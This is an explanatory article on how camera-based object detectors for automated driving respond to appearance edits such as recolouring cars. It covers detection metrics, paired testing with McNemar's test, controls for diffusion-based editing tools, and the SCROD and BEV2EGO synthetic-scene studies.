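# How object detectors for driving respond to small changes in the appearance of objects

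## Small appearance edits and how a detector's response is measured

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that locates objects in an image and assigns each one a class, such as car, bus or pedestrian. Automated vehicles depend on it to plan braking and steering, which requires information about what is on the road and where. Camera images are one of the main sources of that information, along with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The detectors are neural networks that engineers train on large collections of street photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Any ability to recognize a car regardless of its paint comes from these photographs rather than a hand-written rule, so engineers have to test the network to find out how far that ability extends.

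An appearance edit changes how an object looks (its colour, material, pattern, lights or clothing) but keeps its class, position and outline the same. For example, an edit might turn a silver car brown and, ideally, leave the rest of the picture unchanged. If the detector finds the silver car but misses the brown one, the change in colour is probably the cause. Measuring this effect takes some care, because what counts as a miss depends on settings that the tester chooses, and because editing tools tend to change more than the tester asked for.

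### What a detector outputs and when it counts as right

For each image, an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list contains many low-confidence boxes, so the user sets a threshold, say 0.5, and discards every box that scores below it.

A detector's confidence score need not behave like a probability. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, compared confidence with correctness for five detectors on clear daytime images. The average gap was about 0.02 for three YOLO models, which are fast one-stage detectors, 0.20 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, and 0.44 for DETR, which uses a transformer. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore be sensible for one detector but nearly arbitrary for another.

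Testers decide whether a detector's box matches a real object by comparing it with the box that an annotator drew. They usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5, which is the most common cut-off. A box counts as a correct detection if its IoU reaches the cut-off, its class is right, and no box with a higher score has already been matched to the same object. A real object without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a matching object is a false positive.

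The class condition matters in colour tests. Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around a yellow car but labels it "bus". The car counts as a miss if the class must be correct, and as a hit if the tester ignores class. For a vehicle that has to brake, detecting a bus in the right place is far better than detecting nothing, so the two rules measure different things and a study should state which one it uses.

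Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is made by sorting all boxes of a class by confidence and computing precision and recall as each box is added. AP50 uses an IoU cut-off of 0.5. The stricter version used with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages AP over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. mAP is the mean of AP over classes.

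### Corruption, noise, appearance and meaning

A good detector should respond differently to different kinds of image change. An image corruption, such as fog or blur from camera shake, degrades the whole image. This removes information, so some loss of performance is expected.

To create optimised pixel noise, an attacker who knows the network computes, step by step, which tiny changes to the pixels of a street scene will most disrupt detection. Each colour value can typically change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a pedestrian at a crossing looks the same to a person, but the detector may miss the pedestrian.

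An appearance edit is perfectly visible, and a person can describe it in words: "make the car brown". That puts it among the semantic edits, the changes that have a name in ordinary language. The right output is the same box with the same class. (An algorithm can also search for the paint pattern that a detector handles worst, which borrows the method of pixel noise and applies it to appearance.)

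Some semantic edits change what the object means, so the detector's output should change too. Turning a red traffic light green alters the colour of a few dozen pixels, and a detector that still outputs "red" would be wrong. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what the correct output is after the edit. This is easy for a car recoloured brown, but not for a white van given ambulance markings, because a detector may well have a separate class for emergency vehicles.

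Of these, corruption has the longest record of systematic testing. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) applied 15 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to three existing datasets at five levels of severity each. Its main score, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is the unweighted average of AP over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by AP on the clean images.

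Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs. It kept only a third on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, where its AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2. More natural conditions also lowered scores, but by varying amounts. Realistic dense fog, which other researchers had rendered into the Cityscapes images, cut AP from 36.4 to 18.7. A detector trained only on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Rain made little difference (27.8 against 27.6), possibly because many of the "rainy" photographs show little more than a wet road.

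Newer detectors still have this problem. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors on corrupted images and on images with optimised pixel noise, and found that robustness had improved less than accuracy on clean images, which had risen steadily. Mahin and colleagues trained detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and darkness from the ACDC dataset. For YOLO11m, the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.68 in clear weather, 0.69 in fog and 0.32 at night. At night its AP fell by 22% for cars and by 78% for buses, but the figure for buses is unreliable because the night set contains only 57 of them.

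The clear images and the night images in that comparison also come from different datasets and show different streets, so any fall in the score mixes the effect of darkness with the effects of everything else that differs. An appearance edit avoids this by changing one thing in a scene and keeping the rest the same.

The corruption results suggest that the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to how much it will hurt a detector. Michaelis and colleagues plotted the root mean square change in pixel values for each corruption against the performance that Faster R-CNN retained. The correlation was weak and positive (r = 0.45), so corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to reduce performance less. Fog and brightness changes shift the whole image but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels and severely reduces performance. Recolouring a car also preserves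 its edges, so its effect may be similar to fog's, but this is a guess that would need testing.

Nominal severity is also a poor guide to how much an image has changed. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far standard corruptions move an image from the original. For "saturate", which alters the colours of the whole image, level 3 was closer to the original than level 2 on all three of their measures. They also warn that when a corruption bends the image, the annotators' boxes do not bend with it, so a detector loses points for locating the object correctly. Any edit that moves an object's outline would cause the same problem, which is why an appearance edit is defined as one that leaves the outline unchanged.

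### Why colour can matter to a model that should ignore it

The simplest reason is that some colours are rare in the training data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, had five annotators record the colour and type of about 50,000 vehicles in three driving datasets: KITTI (Karlsruhe and its surroundings), BDD100K (several American cities) and nuImages (Boston and Singapore). They kept only vehicles whose boxes cover at least 8,000 pixels, roughly 90 by 90, because colour is hard to judge on smaller ones. The shares, in per cent, were these:

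| Colour | KITTI | BDD100K | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.3 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| Grey | 22.8 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| White | 20.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Red | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Blue | 5.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Yellow | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Green | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Other | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 10.1 | 11.6 | 15.5 |

(The published KITTI column adds up to about 103.) Black, grey and white make up roughly 70 to 74% in every column. nuImages has about 46 white vehicles for every green one. Brown has no category, so brown cars must be counted under "other" or a neighbouring colour. Their exact share can't be read from the table, but they cannot be common if the annotators used the labels as intended.

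The labels are also less reliable than the decimal figures make them look. The five annotators labelled a shared sample of about 3,000 vehicles, and all five agreed on the colour of fewer than half. Much of the disagreement is between a colour and "unknown" rather than between two colours. Still, light and camera settings change how paint looks, and a dark blue car can look black at dusk.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues counted car colours but ran no detector on them, so the table doesn't show which cars detectors will miss. A car in a rare colour isn't necessarily harder to detect, since a network trained on thousands of cars in a handful of colours may have learned the shape well enough to detect a green one.

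Contrast with the background is a separate mechanism that may have little to do with training data. A grey car on grey asphalt under a grey sky has faint edges, whatever the network has learned. Low contrast also makes cars harder for people to see. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point to preliminary evidence that vehicle colour correlates with crash risk among human drivers, which they link to visibility. A colour needs testing against several backgrounds, because if a detector misses brown cars only in front of autumn woods, the colour alone doesn't explain the misses.

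Colour can also lead a detector to confuse one class with another. If most of the large yellow vehicles in the training set are buses, training rewards the network for treating yellow as evidence for "bus", which makes a yellow car harder to classify correctly. The strength of this association depends on how often each colour occurs with each vehicle type, which the tables of Fernández Llorca and colleagues don't show because they list colour and type separately. The corruption benchmark provides some indirect evidence that detectors rely heavily on surface cues. When Michaelis and colleagues added to the training set a copy of each image with its textures replaced by those of random paintings, AP on the corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, with almost no loss on clean ones. The extra images make texture unreliable and push the network to use shape instead. This helps with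 noise and blur, but the result doesn't show whether it would help with a yellow car.

### The paired test

A paired test runs the same detector, with the same settings, on an original image and a copy in which one attribute has changed. The two images are called an edited pair. In an invented example, a tester takes 1,000 photographs, each with one annotated car, recolours every car brown and records whether the detector finds the car in each version.

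| | Found after the edit | Missed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Found before the edit | 900 | 40 |
| Missed before the edit | 15 | 45 |

The detector finds 940 of the 1,000 cars before the edit and 915 after it, so recall falls from 94.0% to 91.5%. After the edit, it misses 40 cars that it found before and finds 15 that it missed before. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the detector finds the object in one image and misses it in the other, is therefore (40 + 15)/1,000 = 5.5%. This is more than twice the fall in recall, because the 15 cars gained offset some of the 40 lost when recall is calculated.

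McNemar's test checks whether the fall could be due to chance. It ignores the 945 pairs in which the detector's result stayed the same and uses only the 55 in which it flipped. If brown paint had no tendency to help or hurt, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 27 or 28 in each direction. The actual counts were 40 and 15. The test statistic is the squared difference between these counts divided by their sum, (40 − 15)²/55 = 11.4. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of at least 11.4 less than one time in a thousand.

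Pairing makes the result much clearer. If the tester had found 940 of 1,000 silver cars in one set of photographs and 915 of 1,000 brown cars in another, the corresponding statistic would be only about 4.6, because the difficulty of the scenes would also vary between the sets. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten edits of the same car, or ten frames from the same second of video, do not count as ten pairs. It also measures only the net direction of the changes. If 28 cars were lost and 27 gained, the statistic would be practically zero, even though the flip rate would still be 5.5% and the detector would have changed its output on 55 cars because of their paint.

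### What the editing tool does by itself

Some of the flips in the example may be caused by the editing tool used to make the cars brown, rather than by the colour itself. Such tools are now often diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, guided by text or other inputs. A diffusion model can fill a masked region inside a photograph (inpainting) or everything around an object that it keeps (outpainting). In both cases, it may redraw fine detail that the edit was not meant to change.

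The remedy is to run a null edit, in which the tool processes the same image without changing the attribute, and count the flips. The number to expect varies a good deal. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied a null edit to 500 images. Its models answer questions about pictures rather than draw boxes, but the problem is the same. When the tool was told only to preserve the content, the model's answer changed for 3.6% of the images, and for 8.0% when the model reasoned step by step. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which edits faces to probe detectors of faked images, had a flip rate of 0% when its tool only reconstructed the picture. A flip rate of 5.5% for brown cars could therefore come mostly from the colour change or mostly from the tool, and the table of 1,000 pairs cannot show which.

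Suppose the tester adds null edits to the invented example and finds that 20 cars disappear and 18 appear. The tool alone then has a flip rate of 3.8%, which makes the 5.5% for brown paint much less striking. But the null edit's losses and gains nearly cancel, leaving recall at 93.8%, and brown paint still lowers recall by 2.3 points from there. Comparing the brown copy with the null copy is fairest because both have been through the tool. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024) does something close to this for segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. It uses validation images reconstructed by its own pipeline as the baseline.

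A null edit may change the picture far less than the real edit, so it can underestimate the damage from redrawing. *What Generation Knows* (2026), a paper on models that both generate and interpret images, uses a stricter control that alters the same region by a matching amount while preserving what the picture shows. For the brown car, this control might be a silver car with different shading or grain on the bodywork.

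The tester also has to check that the edit did what it should. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and very little outside it. Edits often go wrong without such precautions. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026), also on segmentation, an editor without mask guidance lost track of the couch it was meant to alter and changed much of the background. In *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026), researchers used a commercial image editor to recolour vehicles in surveillance photographs, with instructions to keep pose and background. They accepted 6,028 of the 14,040 results (43%). In a detector test, testers should reject images before seeing the detector's output, because otherwise they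 may remove the failures the test is meant to find.

Generators are also random, so running one again with the same instruction gives a different brown car. For this reason, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) generate every scene nine times in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*. From here on, a systematic error means a failure that recurs for a describable combination of attributes and persists when the image is regenerated. Errors found this way are still errors on synthetic images, so the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a model's behaviour on synthetic and real images, must be measured separately.

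### Why mAP can hide a flip, and why a flip can be trivial

Most published detector results are mAP values, but comparing mAP before and after an edit tends to hide the changes a paired test is meant to measure. Losses and gains offset each other in mAP, as they do in recall. mAP also averages over classes, so if AP for cars falls by 2.5 points and the other nine classes in a set of ten do not change, mAP falls by only 0.25 points.

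AP can also stay the same after an edit that makes the detector miss cars, because it depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values. For example, a detector might output four boxes for a scene with four cars, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. The box at 0.60 is a false positive and the other three are correct, so one car has no box and AP is 0.69. If an edit halves every confidence, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.275, the ranking and AP don't change. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds three cars before the edit and none after it.

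False positives also make it hard to compare results by car colour, because a box around an empty patch of road has no car colour to record. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) had the same problem with pedestrians and skin tone. For images containing several people, the study used only metrics that exclude false positives. To use AP, it kept only the images in which everyone had the same skin tone label, and the results then contradicted the earlier ones. Recall and miss rate avoid the problem because every real object has a known attribute, whether or not the detector finds it.

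Flip rates exaggerate small changes near the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, a car whose confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.52 does not, although the second change is about twenty times as large and leaves the car close to being missed. Moving the threshold to 0.4 would erase the first flip. It is therefore worth recording the change in confidence for every pair, including those that did not flip, and recomputing the flip rate at several thresholds. If brown paint has an effect at 0.50 but not at 0.45 or 0.55, the result reflects the choice of threshold more than the paint.

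## Generated street scenes with cars of chosen colours

Testing a detector on brown cars requires many pictures of brown cars that differ in place, size and pose. Street photographs contain too few, and some combinations, such as a brown sports car on a beach, may never appear in them. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) introduces SCROD, a method that generates pictures of one car with a chosen type, colour, size and angle. In 2024 the same researchers, who work at Bosch and the University of Tübingen, extended the approach to street scenes with two or three cars in a new version called BEV2EGO. Some SCROD pictures are striking examples of a colour change that corrects a detector's output, and BEV2EGO provides enough scenes to judge how typical they are.

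### How SCROD builds a picture

The simplest approach would be to describe the picture to a text-to-image model. Boreiko and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used diffusion model. They asked for a centred blue sports car, turned by 50 degrees, on a grey background, and generated it with four random seeds, which set the noise the generator starts from. The car usually pointed the wrong way, the edge of the image cut part of it off, and one picture mixed up the colours of the car and the background. SCROD avoids these problems by using a separate model to control each property of the car. It is named after its steps: segment, control, rotate, outpaint and detect.

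The process starts with a real side-view photograph of a car, which determines the type of car. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects in images, then cuts the car out of its background.

The next step changes the car's colour. A Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness, reduces the car to a line drawing. A diffusion model then generates a new car in the colour given by a text such as "new green sports car", while ControlNet, an add-on network that makes the model follow an extra input image, matches the car's shape to the drawing. Because the model redraws the whole car, the green car can also differ from the original in its reflections, its windows or the grain of its bodywork. SAM then cuts out the new car.

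SCROD turns the car using Zero-1-to-3, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a large collection of 3D objects. Given one picture of an object, Zero-1-to-3 predicts what the object looks like from another angle. SCROD therefore doesn't need a 3D model of each car, but the network has to generate the front and rear from a side view that doesn't show them. Another diffusion model then raises the resolution of the picture fourfold. SCROD shrinks the car and moves it around the image without using another network.

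At this point the car stands on a plain background, and the tester can already run a detector on it. To create a natural background, an outpainting model fills in everything around the car. Boreiko and colleagues had to train their own because existing inpainting models tended to extend the car past its edge and make it larger, so the true box would be wrong and a sedan might become another type of car. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training set held 19,721 photographs from COCO and BDD100K. For each, the model received only the cut-out vehicles, people and traffic lights, along with an automatically written caption, and learned to restore the rest. The finished model adds shadows and reflections that fit the car, which pasting the car into a photograph would not do.

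The listed steps add up to about 50 seconds per picture on a single data-centre GPU. Colouring and enlarging the car take 39 of those seconds.

### A pink coupe and other examples

The first experiments used plain backgrounds in eleven colours, with 16 seeds for the rotation step. They tested five detectors. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS were the most accurate detectors in a popular software library, and the other two were the smallest and one of the largest versions of YOLOv5. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, for some of the combinations on which a detector did worst.

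| Car and background | YOLOv5n (small) | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car on blue, turned −90° | 98 | 90 | 96 | 94 | 83 |
| Sports car of any colour on grey, turned −50°, shrunk sixfold | 70 | 50 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Yellow sports car on grey, side view, shrunk twofold | 94 | 31 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pink smart car on any background, turned −90°, shrunk twofold | 100 | 100 | 55 | 19 | 38 |
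| Sedan of any colour on blue, side view, shrunk sixfold | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all combinations | 59 | 30 | 17 | 27 | 7 |

RetinaNet failed on every yellow sports car in the third row, usually misclassifying it as a motorcycle, while Faster R-CNN failed on none. But in two of the five rows the car's colour doesn't matter. Faster R-CNN failed on the heavily shrunken sports car in every colour, most often misclassifying it as an airplane. Boreiko and colleagues conclude from the averages that detectors perform well on their synthetic images. That conclusion is fair for the large YOLOv5, which had a 7% error rate, but hardly for the small one, which had a 59% error rate.

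Natural backgrounds produced the clearest examples of the effect of colour. In one, a pink coupe, turned by −30° and shrunk fivefold, appears in a city during a thunderstorm. Over 16 generated backgrounds, FCOS misclassified the car every time and RetinaNet 15 times, typically as a bus, while Faster R-CNN made no errors. When the researchers made the coupe black and kept its size and angle, the predictions changed to "car". The results were similar for an orange smart car on a rainy lawn. RetinaNet and FCOS misclassified it in all 16 versions, with RetinaNet reporting a truck or a bus, and Faster R-CNN misclassified it in none. Changing this car's colour to black also corrected the errors.

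Pink and orange cars are rare in Britain, where the motor industry's trade association, SMMT, counted only 145 pink cars and 10,754 orange ones among new registrations in 2024. Mistaking a car for a bus is also one of the milder errors. Faster R-CNN failed more seriously with a more ordinary colour. It recognised a brown sports car in a forest in only one of 16 pictures, and in the others it reported a boat, a bench, a bed, a train or nothing. The researchers don't report how the detector did with the same car in another colour.

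Boreiko and colleagues kept the seed for the car fixed and varied only the seed for the background, so all 16 pictures of the pink coupe show the same generated car. The error therefore doesn't depend on a particular street or sky. It may still depend on how ControlNet generated this one pink coupe, and the black coupe was generated separately. The outpainting prompt also names the car's colour, so the background can change along with the paint. This makes the comparison less controlled than one between an edited pair, and there is no null edit to compare it with.

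Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator can't be causing these errors, since most of them affect some detectors and not others. If Faster R-CNN finds the pink coupe every time, the pictures must show a recognisable car, but RetinaNet and FCOS could still be reacting to some trace of the generator, such as smeared texture, that Faster R-CNN ignores. The argument also doesn't cover the black sports car on a blue background, on which all five detectors failed at least 83% of the time and reported objects such as a mouse, a kite and a giraffe.

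Other small changes correct errors as well as a change of colour does. FCOS mistook a purple SUV on a foggy beach for a bus in all 16 versions, but recognised 13 of the 16 when the researchers shrank the image by a factor of 2 instead of 4.5. It mistook a purple coupe for a suitcase in all 16 versions, and turning the car by ten degrees corrected every one. Boreiko and colleagues call such errors brittle. A detector that changes its answer after a ten-degree turn was probably already close to the right one, and a change of colour may have an effect of about the same size. The pink coupe shows that colour can change the result, but measuring how often it does requires scenes chosen at random rather than for their failures.

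### From a map of the road to a driver's view

BEV2EGO is named after the bird's-eye view (BEV) in which it plans a scene and the camera's first-person, or ego, view of that scene. The plan is a flat map of a crossroads. A program places cars on the map and gives each a type, a colour, a direction and a size. Geometry then determines where each car appears in the picture and how large it is. The method assumes a pinhole camera, so a car twice as far away appears half as tall.

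A car's position also affects which sides of it the camera sees. If a car is directly ahead and facing away, the camera sees only its rear. If the same car is 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left, the camera views it at an angle of about 14 degrees (the arctangent of 5/20) and also sees part of its side. BEV2EGO corrects the viewing angle for this before it rotates the car. It also adjusts how steeply the camera looks down on the car, between 5 and 15 degrees, using a rule of thumb because it has no 3D model of the car.

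The outpainting model then fills in the scene. Given only two cut-out cars, it might put the road in the wrong place or leave it out, so BEV2EGO also gives it the position of the road through a ControlNet. To choose among outpainting models, the researchers ran a benchmark in which a separate network answered questions about the generated pictures, such as whether there is a sedan, what colour it is and whether the road is asphalt. A good score shows that the right things are usually in the picture, but not that the outlines of the cars stayed exactly where they were.

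For the main experiment, the program drew 1,200 scenes with two cars each. It chose at random among five car types, eleven colours, six backgrounds (forest, beach, city, snowy street, highway and lakeside) and angles from −90° to 90° in steps of ten. It also varied position and size, and reduced the image resolution by a factor of up to four. The researchers generated each scene with nine seeds. Type, colour and angle alone allow about a thousand versions of one car and about a million combinations of two, so the 1,200 scenes cover only a small fraction of the possibilities.

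The researchers tested ten models. Eight are object detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, five YOLO models and two versions of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector built for speed. The other two, OneFormer and Mask2Former, are segmentation models trained on Cityscapes street scenes. These two label pixels rather than draw boxes, so the researchers drew the tightest box around each region labelled as a car.

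### The Mean Median Score

BEV2EGO reports its results with its own measure, the Mean Median Score (MMS). For each car in a generated picture, the calculation starts with the detector's highest confidence in the class "car" among the boxes that overlap the true box by at least a chosen IoU. If no box overlaps enough, this confidence is 0. The MMS is 1 minus the median confidence over the nine seeds, averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. The researchers treat it as the probability that the detector finds no car in the right place, so higher is worse, and print it multiplied by 100.

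Suppose the nine confidences for a brown coupe at an IoU cut-off of 0.50 are 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The median is the fifth value, 0.85, which gives 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. At a cut-off of 0.75, some boxes no longer fit well enough, and the median might fall to 0.55, which gives 0.45. At 0.95 the median might be 0, which gives 1. The mean over these three cut-offs is (0.15 + 0.45 + 1)/3 = 0.53, so the score is 53. The real calculation uses ten cut-offs.

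The median protects the score against a few badly generated pictures, but it also works rather like a majority vote. If the fifth confidence in the example fell from 0.85 to 0.35, the median at a cut-off of 0.50 would fall to 0.40 and the score at that cut-off would rise from 15 to 60, although only one picture in nine had changed.

The score also measures confidence rather than misses. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.60 scores 40, and one that does so with a confidence of 0.95 scores 5, though neither misses a car at a threshold of 0.5. Mahin and colleagues found that detectors differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so MMS is safer for comparing colours within one detector than for comparing detectors. Only the class "car" counts, so a perfect box labelled "bus" with no confidence for "car" scores 100, the same as no box.

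This matters for one of the study's main findings. YOLOv5x6 has the highest mAP on COCO of all the detectors, 54.1, but its MMS at an IoU of 0.50 is 31.5. Faster R-CNN has a lower mAP, 46.7, but a much better MMS of 11.2. The researchers conclude that testers should examine the weakest groups of images as well as the average. That's sensible advice, but part of the gap in MMS could come from YOLOv5x6 assigning lower confidences to cars it does find.

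### Scores by colour and car type

Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that, for a given pose, a vehicle's appearance depends mainly on its type and colour. The BEV2EGO appendix lists the score for all 55 combinations of type and colour at an IoU cut-off of 0.50. The values below are averages over the ten models. The last column and last row are plain means of the printed values, and these means are not in the appendix.

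| Colour | Coupe | Sedan | Sports car | Smart car | SUV | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.4 | 38.1 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 25.7 | 30.3 |
| Black | 24.2 | 28.4 | 39.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| Grey | 20.6 | 20.5 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Yellow | 22.3 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| Red | 19.1 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| Blue | 22.9 | 18.0 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
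| Green | 24.1 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 26.6 |
| Brown | 27.0 | 24.8 | 32.3 | 29.9 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| Pink | 19.6 | 23.9 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Orange | 21.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| Purple | 19.5 | 23.5 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 25.9 |

Brown is the worst colour for coupes, at 27.0 against 19.1 for red. The worst colour is white for sedans, black for sports cars, pink for smart cars and orange for SUVs. Blue does best overall, with the lowest score for sedans and SUVs and a tie with red for sports cars. The researchers conclude that no colour is best or worst for every type of car.

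The effect of colour also differs between models. YOLOv5n does much better on red SUVs than on yellow ones (34.8 against 55.6, where lower is better), but YOLOv5x6 does slightly worse on the red ones (38.3 against 36.4). Faster R-CNN scores 28.2 on white sedans and 5.0 on grey ones.

White and black cars have the two worst means, though they should be the easiest if detectors struggled with colours because they were rare in training. According to Motor1, a car news site, 34% of cars worldwide in 2024 were white and 22% black, while brown and purple had 1% each. BEV2EGO draws its eleven colours at random, so pink, orange, purple and brown make up about a third of its cars. Weighting the colour means by the worldwide shares, with silver counted as grey, slightly worsens the overall score, from 25.9 to 26.8, so the unusual colours do not seem to make the results look worse than they would be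 on a real street.

This counts against rarity as the main explanation, at least in these scenes, although nobody has counted the car colours in COCO for this comparison. Contrast with the background could be part of the explanation, for instance when a white car is on a snowy street or a black one is in a dark forest. This can't be checked from the appendix, which lists colour by car type and background by car type, but not colour by background.

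Individual scenes in the BEV2EGO paper also show that no colour is always safe. Black paint corrected the errors in both of SCROD's examples, but Faster R-CNN mistook a black sports car, partly hidden behind a green SUV, for a boat. The scene was by a lake, which may have made "boat" a more likely guess. Faster R-CNN recognised the car after the researchers changed the colour. In other scenes, changing the colour from pink to red or from white to grey corrected the error, as did increasing the resolution.

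### How large the colour effect is

One way to compare colour with the other factors the researchers varied is to take the mean score for each value of a factor and find the gap between the best and the worst. The figures for colour, type and background are averages over the ten models.

| Factor | Best | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (11 values) | Blue, 22.0 | White, 30.3 | 8.3 |
| Car type (5 values) | Coupe and SUV, 22.3 | Sports car, 30.1 | 7.8 |
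| Background (6 values) | Lakeside, 23.9 | Highway, 28.6 | 4.7 |
| Model (10 values) | OneFormer, 8.6 | YOLOv5n, 49.5 | 40.9 |

The choice of model matters about five times as much as the colour of the car, though differences in how models assign confidence may account for some of that gap. Colour and car type appear to matter about equally. The researchers give no comparable figure for occlusion, which they report only in graphs and example scenes, but the examples show a clear effect. YOLOv5n missed a blue coupe behind a red sports car, and in other scenes detectors recognised a car once less of it was hidden. Viewing angle also matters. Most of the models do worst on SUVs viewed from directly in front or from directly behind, which is the usual view from a following vehicle.

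The appendix gives neither error bars nor the number of cars used for each value. If the program chose types and colours evenly, the 2,400 cars in the 1,200 scenes include about 44 of each combination. The brown coupes differ from the red ones in distance, angle, background, resolution and how much of the car is hidden, so chance alone could produce a sizeable gap between their values.

A rough calculation shows how large chance differences between colours could be. If the scores of individual cars have a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean of 44 cars has a standard error of 25/√44 = 3.8 points. The paper gives no standard deviation, so 25 is a guess, but it is plausible for scores that run from 0 to 100 and average 26. If colour had no effect, the best and worst of eleven such means would still differ by about 12 points on average. The actual gaps are 7.9 points for coupes, 10.8 for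 SUVs, 12.0 for smart cars, 13.7 for sports cars and 20.1 for sedans, which average 12.9. Under this assumption, most of the variation between colours within a car type could be noise, including the difference between red and brown coupes. The gap for sedans is the most likely exception.

Averaging over ten models doesn't solve the problem, because all ten were given the same pictures. If the brown coupes happened to be further away, they would be harder for every model to detect.

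The means over all five car types are steadier. Each colour has about 218 cars, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst of the eleven colours, and the observed gap is 8.3. Colour may therefore have a real effect of a few points. The evidence for an effect of car type is stronger, even though the observed gap is slightly smaller, at 7.8 points. Each type has about 480 cars, and chance alone would produce a gap of only 2 or 3 points between the best and worst of five groups that size.

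Generating each scene in all eleven colours would measure the effect of colour far more precisely from the same number of pictures. Recolouring cars in real photographs uses the same approach. The researchers changed only the colour in single scenes with known errors, but for the large table they drew colours at random along with everything else.

Because MMS is an average, even a reliable gap of 8 points would be hard to translate into missed cars. It could mean that the typical confidence for "car" falls from 0.78 to 0.70, with no change in what the detector reports at a threshold of 0.5, or that 8 more cars in every 100 go entirely unrecognised.

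The researchers repeated the experiment with more crowded scenes, in which two cars follow each other in one lane and a third comes the other way. The ranking of the models was similar to that for two cars, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.78 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). They did not publish a colour table for these scenes, so it is unknown whether white sedans and black sports cars would again have the worst results.

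### The comparison with real cars

The best check on the synthetic results would be real photographs with the same cars, colours, angles and positions, but the researchers note that no such dataset exists, which is why they built BEV2EGO. They instead used real images to check one factor, occlusion. They took photographs of real cars, cut the cars out with SAM and slid one in front of another, making 600 pictures over six backgrounds. They then measured how MMS changed as more of the rear car was hidden, and compared this with synthetic cars seen from the side.

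Averaged over the levels of occlusion, the Spearman correlation between the real and synthetic results was 0.91 for the five detectors in the main part of the paper and 0.66 for all ten. The researchers took both figures as evidence that findings on synthetic images carry over well to real ones.

The lower figure deserves more weight because it includes every model tested. The coefficients were averaged over occlusion levels, so each one probably compares the order of the detectors at one level. Only five detectors were ranked, so swapping two neighbours is enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.9, and 0.91 means that the order was nearly the same. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every detector did twice as badly on synthetic cars as on real ones.

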